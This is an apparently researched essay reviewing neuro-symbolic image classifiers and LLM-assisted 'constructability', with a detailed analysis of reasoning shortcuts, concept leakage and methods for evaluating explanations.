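The Alexplainable project tried to rebuild an image classifier from a written structure with a language model's help. *From Deep Learning to Constructability* (Gédéon and Segerie, 2024) describes the project as a prototype for a much more ambitious plan.

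The project starts from an ontology, a graph of which features make up which others. For example, a window, a car body and wheels make up a car. The language model Claude then extends the graph one training picture at a time, adding whatever each requires. It added, for instance, that company information and safety warnings make up a sign, which in turn suggests a temporary fence. Gédéon and Segerie thought the result worked fairly well, but noticed that the graph kept growing with the number of pictures. They suggested having Claude reorganise it periodically.

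They tested the idea on one class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The class consists mostly of daisies, and the task was to tell them from everything else. The graph for this class contained only a stem, a leaf, and a flower head made of a disc and petals. It didn't include how the parts were arranged.

The Segment Anything model cut each photograph into regions. The models Claude and LLaVA made too many mistakes when sorting the regions into petals, discs and other parts, so the researchers sorted them by hand. They then trained a tiny network, with at most three convolutional layers, for each node of the graph. Combining the petal and disc networks gave a flower-head detector that was right 85% of the time.

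The full classifier scored 79% in the first version of the essay and 76% in a later one, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network of similar size, trained without the graph, scored 92%. The gap of 13 to 16 points therefore came from the structure itself, or from the way the parts were trained and combined, and not from the small size. The essay gave the size limit as both 1,000 neurons and 1,000 parameters, and one reader asked which was correct, since a network with 1,000 parameters would be much smaller. The later version gives the size of both systems in parameters.

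The explanation is also only partly readable, because each detector is still a trained network, however small.

### The case for constructability

Gédéon and Segerie propose that language models eventually write AI systems as ordinary code, a plan they call constructability. A model would propose one readable change at a time, and people and automatic tests would check it before it was accepted, whereas training adjusts millions of weights at once. *Constructability*, a later copy of the essay, adds that the record of changes would show where each one came from and why it was made. Hybrids with small networks, such as Alexplainable, would be a first step.

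The main precedent cited in *Constructability* is the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, its rating rose from about 2,750 to 3,530 while its code stayed at roughly 14,000 lines. The essay also cites Eureka, in which a language model writes the formulas that reward a robot in training. These formulas outperform those written by human experts. Another copy of the essay lists the face detectors used in digital cameras before deep learning as a precedent.

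None of these is a close match for image classification. Stockfish receives the exact position of every piece, so it doesn't have to recognize pieces in an image. The best-known early face detector, by Viola and Jones, worked from pixels, but a learning algorithm chose its features using thousands of example faces. Gédéon and Segerie concede that people have not solved ImageNet without deep learning, and they call it a central open question whether anything other than a large, densely connected network can solve it.

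A common objection is the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. Gédéon and Segerie reply that the lesson calls for computation and search, not deep learning, and that they would use plenty of both to write code. This is a fair reply about how the code is written, but Sutton also warned against building human knowledge into the finished program, and a graph of petals and stems does that.

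Other readers questioned whether review would make the code safe. One cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. If the hidden fault resembles an ordinary mistake, reviewers must catch every mistake to be sure of finding it. The reader suggested strict limits on what the code may contain, like those for spacecraft software. On the project's funding page, another reader argued that a system of many weaker models would be safer than one stronger model. Gédéon thought this made sense but worried that the combined system could fail spectacularly without precise review.

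### Does cheap writing solve the scaling problem?

Language models largely remove the work that each new class requires, which is the usual objection to hand-written structures. Sinha and colleagues' system writes its rules without a human author, and Wüst and colleagues' search finds a program in seconds.

But these systems were often limited by something other than the work of writing rules. Alexplainable had a usable graph and still needed people to sort the regions. NeSyFOLD learns its rules from data, so no one has to write them, yet its accuracy fell to 44% with only ten classes. The transformer version shows that such a decline isn't inevitable, though its rules have very little structure. None of these systems was tested on more than 43 classes at once, so the results don't show whether making rules easy to write is enough for thousands. The Alexplainable result is also weak evidence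 against constructability today, because it depended on models from early 2024. According to Manifund's funding page, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine learning*, only Claude Opus was reliable enough at the time.

Someone must still check the rules, which takes longer the more a model writes. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per condition, checking a thousand classes with ten conditions each would take about 83 hours, which is feasible. If the graph instead gained one entry for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, the review would take more than 10,000 hours, or over five working years.

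Thirty seconds may also be too little time to review a rule. The condition "red" can look reasonable, and a reviewer has to know that the colour is a coincidence in the examples to reject it. Another language model could do some of the checking, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the rules. Concept-RuleNet uses the same model to write the rules and rate their plausibility.

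Reviewers can save time by starting with the rules that classify the most images. NeSyFOLD already lists its rules roughly in that order, and Padalkar and colleagues suggest looking for biases at the top of the list. This would catch a common error early, but a bad rule for a rare case could go unnoticed near the bottom for a long time.

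## When a symbol does not mean what its name says

A reviewer can approve every rule in a classifier and still be misled, because the rules refer to shapes and relations only by name. The network determines whether the output called "octagonal" responds to octagons, and that output may respond to something else even when the classifier labels images correctly.

A classifier might use the rule "stop sign if red and octagonal". A network turns each picture into two outputs, "red" and "octagonal", and the rule computes the label from them. The training pictures are labelled only "stop sign" or "other", so only those labels determine what the two outputs come to mean. The outputs could end up swapped, with "red" responding to octagons and "octagonal" responding to the colour.

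| Sign | Network's report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | Red, octagonal | Stop sign |
| Red circle | Not red, octagonal | Other |
| Blue octagon | Red, not octagonal | Other |
| Blue circle | Not red, not octagonal | Other |

All four labels are right, and the program has applied the rule correctly each time. But its explanation for rejecting the red circle as a stop sign is that the circle is an octagon that isn't red. Further training won't correct this, because the loss depends only on the labels and is already as low as it can go.

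### Counting the shortcuts

This is a reasoning shortcut, like the driving system that explained a correct stop by a red light that wasn't there. To define it exactly, let *g* be the true combination of concepts in a picture and β the rule that turns a combination into a label. The network's behaviour then amounts to a map α from each true combination to the one it reports. A reasoning shortcut is a map that gets at least one combination wrong but leaves every training label unchanged. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count such maps. Subtracting the correct one leaves

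$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training set}\big] - 1$$

In the stop sign example, a red octagon can only map to itself, since no other combination gives "stop sign". Each of the other three combinations can map to any of those three, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps. One is the intended map, and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap, and in another, the "red" output is always on and the "octagonal" output is on only for stop signs.

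Adding more pictures of the same four kinds doesn't reduce the number of shortcuts, but leaving out a kind raises it. Real roads have hardly any blue octagons, and if the training set has none, a blue octagon can map to anything, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 35 shortcuts.

The full count grows very quickly with the number of concepts, so *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that uses a logic solver to count a restricted set of maps before training. For the rule "all three concepts are true", the tool finds six maps. These are evidently the six ways of assigning three names to three concepts, so one of them is correct. For the rule "an odd number of the three are true", it finds 24 maps, or 192 when there is only one training example.

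*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Red" and "octagonal" play the same part in the stop sign rule, so swapping them does not change the rule's result. If the rules fall into groups that share no concepts, each group can have its own swap. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, checking that no two concept values can be swapped is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts, because some are more complicated than a swap. The 2026 paper also provides a program that checks whether the rules allow only the intended meanings.

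*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* describes how a network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if A then B" by never predicting A. For example, a network that never predicts "stop sign" can't break the rule "if it is a stop sign, it is red", even if it hasn't learned to recognize red. The risk is greatest when few pictures have labels and the rules supply most of the training signal.

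### How often training finds them

A count shows only which shortcuts are possible. To find out how often they occur, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid on two tasks, with every combination of concepts in the training set. They kept training new networks until 30 of each kind fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of these networks had learned a shortcut when the task was to say whether an odd number of three bits were 1. On the other task, adding two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% had, depending on the kind of hybrid.

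None of the networks learned a shortcut once the detector processed each bit or digit separately. A detector that processes two digits at once can report 3 + 1 as 1 + 3, or merge several pairs with the same sum. Processing each digit separately prevents both errors. Separate processing is harder to arrange for the stop sign, because the colour and the shape belong to the same object. One could give the colour detector only the sign's average colour, and the shape detector only its outline. The formula then allows no shortcuts if the training set contains all four kinds of sign. Without blue octagons, it allows one, in which the "red" detector always outputs "yes".

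Missing combinations also caused trouble in the experiments. In another addition task, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and no pair mixed an even digit with an odd one. Such a set allows a network to read even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. Even with separate reading, the three hybrids scored 85% to 99% on the sums and less than 1% on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections.)

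The problem also occurs with images other than digits. On real dashcam pictures with 21 concepts, a hybrid built with DeepProbLog scored 71% on what the car should do but 39% on the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on small sets of drawings containing squares, triangles and circles in three colours. The task was to decide whether the drawings in a set matched in their pattern of colours or in their pattern of shapes. DeepProbLog scored 87% on the answers but 25% on the colours and shapes. A network can confuse colour with shape because either can satisfy the rule.

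Shortcuts do the most damage when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. A car whose detectors label pedestrians as red lights still stops correctly for both. If the same detectors go into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this rule change on computer-drawn traffic scenes. DeepProbLog's score fell from 80% to 62%, and that of a Logic Tensor Network fell from 82% to 72%. Some of the drop may reflect a harder task, since a classifier built on CLIP features, with no written rules, also fell from 90% to 81%.

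### What reduces them

One remedy is to label some of the concepts. If people also labelled the colour and shape of every red circle, the swap would no longer fit the training data. Eight shortcuts would remain, all involving signs that aren't red. In the worst case, removing every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new concept.

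A second task can have much the same effect. If the network must also recognise "other red signs", with the rule "red and not octagonal", it would label blue octagons as other red signs if it had swapped the two concepts. Only three shortcuts remain, and their only errors are in the shape of signs that aren't red. The second rule must treat the two concepts differently, though, because "red or octagonal" would not rule out the swap.

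Reconstruction trains another network to redraw the picture from the reported concepts, which penalises reporting the same concepts for two different kinds of sign. This reduces the 26 shortcuts to five. The swap is one of the five, because the drawing network can learn to draw a red circle for "octagonal, not red".

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on the task with 16 pairs of digits. The table gives the scores for reading the digits. "Spreading" means a training term that rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often.

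| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Spreading | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Some concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Spreading and concept labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

No single remedy was enough, and the best combination differed between hybrids. Training networks on two tasks at once worked much better in a separate experiment with three pairs of digits. Networks trained only to add the digits scored about 0% on reading them, those trained only to multiply scored 38% to 78%, and those trained to do both scored at least 98%.

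The driving pictures were harder. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39% to 61%, but its score for the car's actions fell from 71% to 68%. Some of the labels were poor, especially those needed for turning left.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, label only a handful of examples. Their detector recognises a concept by how closely a picture resembles the labelled examples of it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that one example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided pictures of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the network's features. It also reports that neither method removed all the shortcuts on the driving pictures.

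If concept labels are too expensive, the program can still flag the doubtful concepts. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 detectors that all fit the class labels but are pushed to disagree about the concepts. Suppose half of them detect "red" and "octagonal" correctly and the other half swap them. Averaged over the group, a red circle scores 0.5 for each concept, while a red octagon scores 1 for both. These averages don't correct the detectors, but people can use them to decide which concepts to label first. A newer method, NeSyDM, does the same with a single model and matches or improves on bears.

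Even more can go wrong when a model learns the rules as well as the concepts. In the overview's example, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training data never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. It could learn to represent odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could learn such a rule even if people labeled every concept correctly.

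Most of these experiments trained the detectors from scratch. According to the overview, a detector taken from a large pretrained model has probably already learned to separate colour from shape, because image captions mention both, but such models still misidentify some basic concepts.

### A score that contains more than its name

A concept can also be right on every picture and still mislead. Suppose a bottleneck's "red" score is 0.95 for stop signs, 0.80 for no-entry signs and 0.65 for speed-limit signs. All three kinds contain red, so every score is correct after rounding. But the exact score alone identifies the sign, a problem called leakage, so the step that computes the class can ignore the shape and the digits. A person reading "red: yes" would not know that the exact score determined the class.

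*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that researchers first demonstrated leakage in joint training and later in sequential training, where the detector learns only from concept labels. A detector's uncertainty depends on the whole image, so even a score of 0.8 that accurately reflects that uncertainty can contain a clue to the class.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition in terms of mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Concept *i* leaks information about the class if

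$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where Ĉ_i is the score, C_i the true value and *Y* the class. If the three signs are equally common, the true value of "red" reveals nothing about which one it is, because all three are red. The leaking score identifies the sign completely, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Researchers have to estimate these quantities, and the estimates can be unreliable. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their estimate depended on which classifier they used to extract the information, and they tested it mainly on artificial data. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler measure, the accuracy a model gains over the best possible prediction from the true concepts. If the only concept is "red", no model can classify the three signs with more than one-third accuracy, so a model that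 gets them all right must be using leaked information. But this measure doesn't detect leakage when the true concepts are enough to identify the class, even if the model uses leaked information instead.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) looks for leakage in the concepts that should be least useful. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's scores for them, then compares the two. In its example, a model predicts whether a person is male, and its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

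*Measuring What Matters* reports leakage for four designs, on a scale where 0 means none. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, CEM, which represents each concept with a list of numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the picture rather than from its concepts, so it can do so without leakage. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the class prediction depends on the concepts. The figures also come from a single training run.

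Some bottlenecks round every score to yes or no before computing the class, which removes the information hidden in the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc restriction. Even with rounding, a network can still encode the class in a learned pattern of small errors across many concepts. Rounding may also reduce accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete.

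### Looking in the right place

A heatmap can expose a detector that responds to the wrong part of an image, such as an "octagonal" detector that responds to the sky. But a heatmap that covers the sign is weak evidence that the detector is correct, because the swapped detectors for colour and shape would both respond to the sign.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training pictures, and the colours were different in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 100% of the training pictures right but only 23% of the test pictures. When it read a 0 as a 9, the heatmap lay on the digit, as it should, even though the network had used the colour.

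### CLEVR-Hans

Stammer and colleagues then built a dataset to test whether a symbolic layer helps people find and correct such errors. They called it CLEVR-Hans, after the CLEVR pictures of simple shapes and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its questioner's cues. In the three-class version, pictures in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures but can be any colour in the test pictures. The second class has a similar false clue, a small sphere that is always metal.

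The hybrid first turns the picture into a table that lists each object's size, shape, colour, material and position. A second network predicts the class from this table. The explanation highlights the entries that contributed most, so it can show that the prediction depended on the cube being *grey*. A person can then mark that entry as irrelevant, and further training penalises the network for using it. For the ordinary network, whose explanations are heatmaps, the equivalent correction was a set of outlines around the relevant objects.

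| | 3 classes, validation | 3 classes, test | 7 classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| With corrected heatmaps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Hybrid | 98.6% | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| With corrected symbols | 100.0% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

I think of the three-class result as the best case for a symbolic layer.

Correcting the heatmaps made them cover the right objects but hardly changed accuracy, whereas correcting the symbols raised it by almost 10 points. With seven classes, correcting the symbols raised accuracy by less than correcting the heatmaps did (4.0 points against 4.8), although the hybrid was still more accurate overall.

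The comparison also favours the hybrid because its first stage had already trained on labelled CLEVR objects, and because a script simulating the user supplied the true class rules as feedback, which is far more informative than an outline.

A more realistic correction is the single instruction "never use grey". It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Even an instruction that is obviously right can apparently make the classifier worse on other classes, though the results varied a good deal between runs.

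Marconato and colleagues point out that CLEVR-Hans doesn't test for reasoning shortcuts. In this dataset "grey" does mean grey, and the fault lies in how the second network uses it. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the detected table with the true one, the corrected hybrid became almost perfect. If "grey" had actually meant "cube", the instruction to ignore "grey" would have removed the wrong property.

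### Wentworth's argument

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an online essay, that readable names give a false sense of understanding. His example is a small diagram of causes in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either one makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The same kind of diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Replacing the words with random strings would leave the model's content unchanged, but nobody could read it.

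Wentworth sees interpretability as the task of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. A node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than an unlabelled neuron, because in both cases someone has to find out whether it responds reliably to trees. He adds that with neural networks it is at least obvious that we don't know what the parts represent.

Several readers objected. One argued that people can understand a system made of anything if they chose what each part means and designed it to fit, but that they lose this understanding when training sets everything at once. Another pointed out that structure limits what a system can compute, which leaves less to inspect. It would be great progress if researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a causal diagram, even if the nodes had no names, and with an explicit diagram they know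 this from the start.

A third reader agreed with the argument but found the title too strong, because a model with five unlabelled parts is easier to understand than one with 5,000, even if neither a model with a trillion parts nor one with a quadrillion is easy to understand. Someone who works on probabilistic programming replied that large symbolic systems can stay understandable, citing the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software. But people wrote those by hand, and the same person conceded that programs that write such models are at a very early stage.

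The experiments on shortcuts support Wentworth's main point. The networks had sensible names, correct rules and nearly perfect labels, but in most runs the names were wrong. The stop sign rule is a small example of his point about random strings, since swapping its two names leaves the rule unchanged.

But the experiments also show that structure can do more to fix a symbol's meaning than he allows. When the detector read each digit separately and the training set contained every pair of digits, all the networks learned the right meaning for each symbol without any digit labels. The sums would have determined which symbol stood for 7 even if the ten names had been random strings.

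The evidence also supports the reply about learning fairly well. Concepts were most reliable where people had fixed their meaning separately, with labels or a second task, and least reliable where only the final answer guided training. In CLEVR-Hans, labelled concepts let people state the error in one word.

Names also make checking easier. A node called "octagonal" can be tested with some labelled pictures of octagons and other shapes, but someone has to guess what an unnamed neuron means before testing it, and the guess may be wrong, as with the neuron that went from "pool table" to weightlifting. The difference is one of degree, as the third reader said. It matters for a vocabulary of 21 concepts, like the one for the dashcam pictures, but none of these experiments comes near the billions of nodes that worried both sides.

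## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

Suppose a hybrid labels a road sign "50 km/h" and gives the reason "a 5 to the left of a 0, inside a red ring". Evaluators can test whether the picture contains a 5, a 0 and a ring, and whether those detections produced the label (that is, whether the explanation is faithful). They can also test whether a traffic engineer would give the same reason, and whether the reason helps someone, such as an inspector deciding whether to trust the label. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A reasoning shortcut gives a faithful explanation whose concepts are false. FLUENT can select a rule that is true of a bee but played no part in classifying it. Even an explanation that is true, faithful and approved by experts may not reduce the inspector's mistakes.

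### Was the concept in the picture?

The obvious test is to compare the detected concepts with labels from people. This requires labels that describe the individual picture, but they often describe its class. In the standard collection of 11,788 bird photographs, one person marked the attributes of each photograph. Most research on concept bottlenecks uses a processed version, which takes a majority vote within each species and gives all photographs of that species the same 112 labels. A close-up of a bird's head, for example, is still labelled with its species' leg colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the two versions agree on only about 82% of the labels.

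With the processed labels, a network can get every concept right by recognising the species and giving the concepts listed for it. Ordinary bottlenecks get about 95% right. A detector that reported only what each photograph shows would probably score lower, because the labels include typical features even when they are hidden. Detectors can therefore score higher on this test by reporting concepts that nobody can see. The bee results for FLUENT have the same weakness, since every green bee counts as carrying pollen.

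Checking where a concept score comes from is more informative. Saralajew and colleagues built a bottleneck that takes each score from a single patch of the picture, 33 pixels square, so they knew which patch had produced it. After training on the species' labels, the patch was close to the right part 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The network had mostly learned to score the body, wings and tail from the head, which distinguishes the species well. Training on the labels for individual photographs gave 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

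They also blurred the part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch-based model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.44 on average. Blurring a random area lowered it by only about 0.08, but blurring an unrelated part of the bird lowered it by about 0.28, so much of the effect wasn't specific to the named part. CEM displays a score for each concept, from 0 to 1, and stores a list of numbers underlying that score. Its score fell by only 0.03, and by almost as much when an unrelated part was blurred. Yet blurring the named part changed CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases, so the part mattered to the decision even though the score that a user would check hardly changed.

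Researchers who know the correct rule for the classes can also use it in place of the trained final step. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with drawings of single objects from 36 classes that differ in shape, colour and texture. They studied bottlenecks added to a network after it has been trained. The concept detectors in these bottlenecks often have to learn from a different set of pictures or from labels that another model supplies.

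| What the concept detectors learned from | Accuracy with the trained final step | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels on the same kind of drawing | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on abstract patterns | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would get 2.8%. The trained final step hides the problem because it can work even when the concepts are wrong. A large enough set of scores, even meaningless ones, preserves much of the information in the network's features, and the final step can learn to decode it. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random "concepts" did nearly as well as the same number of named ones on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories.

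Random errors in the labels did little harm because they tend to cancel out in training. Grounding DINO's errors were systematic, and it often missed shapes and textures. The detectors trained on its labels still got 85% of the concepts right on average, but most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so a detector that nearly always outputs "absent" can look accurate.

When a hybrid's rules are written in advance and its detectors are trained separately from them, wrong concepts tend to produce wrong labels, so every run tests the explanations. If the detectors are trained through the rules, they can learn a shortcut that produces right labels from wrong concepts.

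### Did the stated reasons produce the label?

The right test of faithfulness depends on how the classifier uses its rules. In a bottleneck, a person can change a concept score and recompute the class, which shows that the scores affect the decision. It is less clear whether the decision also depends on information the user doesn't see. To check this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the displayed concept scores alone. It got 69.7% of the species right, while CEM got 76.9%, so CEM must base some answers on hidden information. When they gave the simple classifier CEM's hidden lists of numbers instead, it reached 75.0%. For an ordinary bottleneck, the corresponding gap was under 4 points, and part of it may come from differences in training.

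To test a post-hoc explanation, researchers have to change the image and check whether the network's output changes as the explanation implies. Editing a concept in the explanation can't show this. Changing "fuzzy body" to "no" might make FLUENT choose another rule, but it wouldn't change the classifier's label. For rules meant to reproduce a whole network, like those of NeSyFOLD, a simpler check is to measure how often they agree with the network.

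It is difficult to remove one part of a picture without adding something else. If a grey rectangle covers a bird's beak, the network's output may change only because the training pictures had no such rectangles. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using a program to draw the birds. Its dataset has 50,500 pictures of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail from a stock of 26 designs. The program can redraw any bird without its beak, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so such pictures are not new to the network.

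Two of the checks use the parts an explanation names as important. The label should stay the same when the program keeps only those parts and change when it removes them. An explanation that names all five parts would pass both checks, so Hesse and colleagues also penalise naming a part whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

Another check compares rankings. The program removes one part at a time and records how far the class score falls, which gives the actual order of importance. It then computes the rank correlation ρ between this order and the order in the explanation, and rescales it:

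$$\text{score} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If the actual order is wings, tail, beak, feet, eyes and the explanation swaps the wings and the tail, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and all of them were weak at ranking the parts. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, did best overall, probably because a map of important patches describes such a network quite accurately.

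ProtoPNet did much worse, although its designers built it to be interpretable. It explains a decision by pairing a patch of the picture with a patch from the training pictures that supposedly looks similar. The two patches shared a part of the bird in only 510 of 1,000 pairs. About a quarter of the patches in the test pictures contained no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts, so they did little to show which part mattered.

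Removing parts one at a time misses some dependencies. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one of them changes little, and both seem unimportant. FunnyBirds also defines its species only by which parts they have, so it can't test an explanation that depends on position. To test "the 5 is to the left of the 0", one would have to redraw the 50 on the sign as 05 and see whether the label changes.

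### Correcting concepts by hand

An intervention replaces a wrong concept score with the correct one. The classifier's answer should improve if it depends on that score and the score measures what the concept's name describes. Saralajew and colleagues explain how this can fail. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the final step learns to use it as evidence about the species. A person who corrects the score by looking at the beak then supplies information about the beak's shape instead, and the effect on the answer no longer reflects what the person saw.

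*NeRD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests interventions on a system that diagnoses skin lesions and writes out its reasons. A program first learns rules that combine pairs of clinical concepts. For each training image, it selects the rules that hold and belong to the correct diagnosis, removes redundant conditions, and turns the remaining concepts into a short text. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then learns to write this kind of text and give a diagnosis for new images. On Derm7pt, a dataset for telling melanoma from other lesions, the texts mention 6 concepts on average, whereas a concept bottleneck model has to score all 28.

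The intervention experiment used only test images that had a wrong diagnosis and at least one wrong concept.

| | Bottleneck | NeRD |
|---|---|---|
| Images corrected | 82 | 73 |
| Concepts corrected per image | 6.56 | 2.26 |
| Accuracy before | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy after | 83.0% | 85.8% |

With 395 test images, these percentages mean that NeRD gained 20 correct diagnoses from about 165 edits, and the bottleneck gained 16 from about 540. NeRD needed far fewer edits, but its lead of four diagnoses is small. Of the 73 wrong NeRD diagnoses, 53 stayed wrong even after every concept mentioned in the text was correct. Either the text left out a concept that mattered, or the diagnosis didn't follow from the text. It doesn't have to follow, because the model also receives the image.

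The corrections came from the dataset's labels, though Yang and colleagues describe this as clinician intervention. A real doctor wouldn't know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, and would sometimes change a concept that was right.

### Counting the differences from an expert's graph

*EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* introduced SHAP graph edit distance (SHAP GED) to compare a classifier's reasons with an expert's. For a single façade, a program builds a graph from the elements' Shapley values. It links an element to a style if the element is present and raised that style's probability, or if the element is absent and its absence lowered the probability. The program then takes the part of the experts' graph for MonuMAI that covers the same elements and styles, and counts the links it would have to add or remove to make the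 two graphs equal.

Here is a made-up façade with three elements and two styles.

| Element | Detected | Effect on Gothic | Effect on Baroque | Classifier's link | Experts' link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed arch | No | −0.15 | +0.05 | Gothic | Gothic |
| Broken pediment | Yes | −0.10 | +0.40 | Baroque | Baroque |
| Rounded arch | Yes | +0.03 | −0.02 | Gothic | Baroque |

The graphs match on the pointed arch and the broken pediment. To make them match on the rounded arch, one has to remove its link to Gothic and add a link to Baroque, so the distance is 2.

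On the real façades, the distance was 0.93 for EXPLANet without a training penalty and 0.55 with the best penalty. If these are averages per façade, wrong links fell from about one per façade to about one for every two façades. The other three penalties gave 0.69, 1.09 and 1.16. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the two highest distances to the exponential formula's emphasis on extreme errors, but chance is more likely the cause, and it may also explain much of the improvement from 0.93 to 0.55.

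A better match also doesn't guarantee better detection. With the penalty that reached 0.55, the detector's average precision fell slightly, from 42.5% to 41.9%. SHAP GED doesn't measure whether the detected elements are actually in the image. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a pointed arch and the classifier counts it towards Gothic, the graphs can still match perfectly.

The distance also does not reflect how large an effect is. In the example, the rounded arch adds two edits because of effects of 0.03 and 0.02, and it would still add two if those effects were ten times as large. Worse, the comparison leaves out any element that has no links. If the rounded arch had slightly lowered the probability of Gothic instead of raising it, it would have had no links and the distance would have been 0, even though the arch would still have counted against Baroque in the classifier's prediction.

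### Asking experts to judge the text

Yang and colleagues asked three people trained in dermatology to judge NeRD's texts for Derm7pt and two to judge those for Fitzpatrick17k, a second collection of skin images. Each expert received four versions of the text for each of eight training cases, without seeing the images or knowing which method had produced which version. The expert rated how likely the lesion was to be malignant or, for Derm7pt, to be a melanoma. Scores were whole numbers from 2 for a confident correct answer to −2 for a confident wrong one.

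| Text shown to the expert | Derm7pt | Fitzpatrick17k |
|---|---|---|
| NeRD's selection of concepts | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| The same with one or two concepts removed | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Selection by WISE, an earlier method | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| All labelled concepts | 0.67 | 0.81 |

These averages appear to come from 24 ratings per version for Derm7pt and 16 for Fitzpatrick17k. If so, NeRD's lead over the full list on Fitzpatrick17k is two points in total across the 16 ratings, and one changed answer could produce that. The comparison also favours NeRD because its program used the correct diagnosis to choose the concepts, so the resulting texts point towards that diagnosis.

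The concepts in these texts came from the dataset's labels, and the experts didn't rate the texts the trained model writes about new images. In those texts, 77% of the concepts are right on Derm7pt and 94% on Fitzpatrick17k. A Derm7pt text that mentions six concepts would therefore contain, on average, more than one wrong concept.

### Do people make better decisions?

Researchers seldom test such explanations on people. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano examined 273 studies that combine deep learning with rules, trees or other symbolic structures. They found few experiments with human participants, and they recommend user studies, or tests designed for auditors, wherever the stakes are high. Shi and colleagues claimed that the Semantic Computing Network was easier to interpret, but they did not test whether anyone understood its decisions better.

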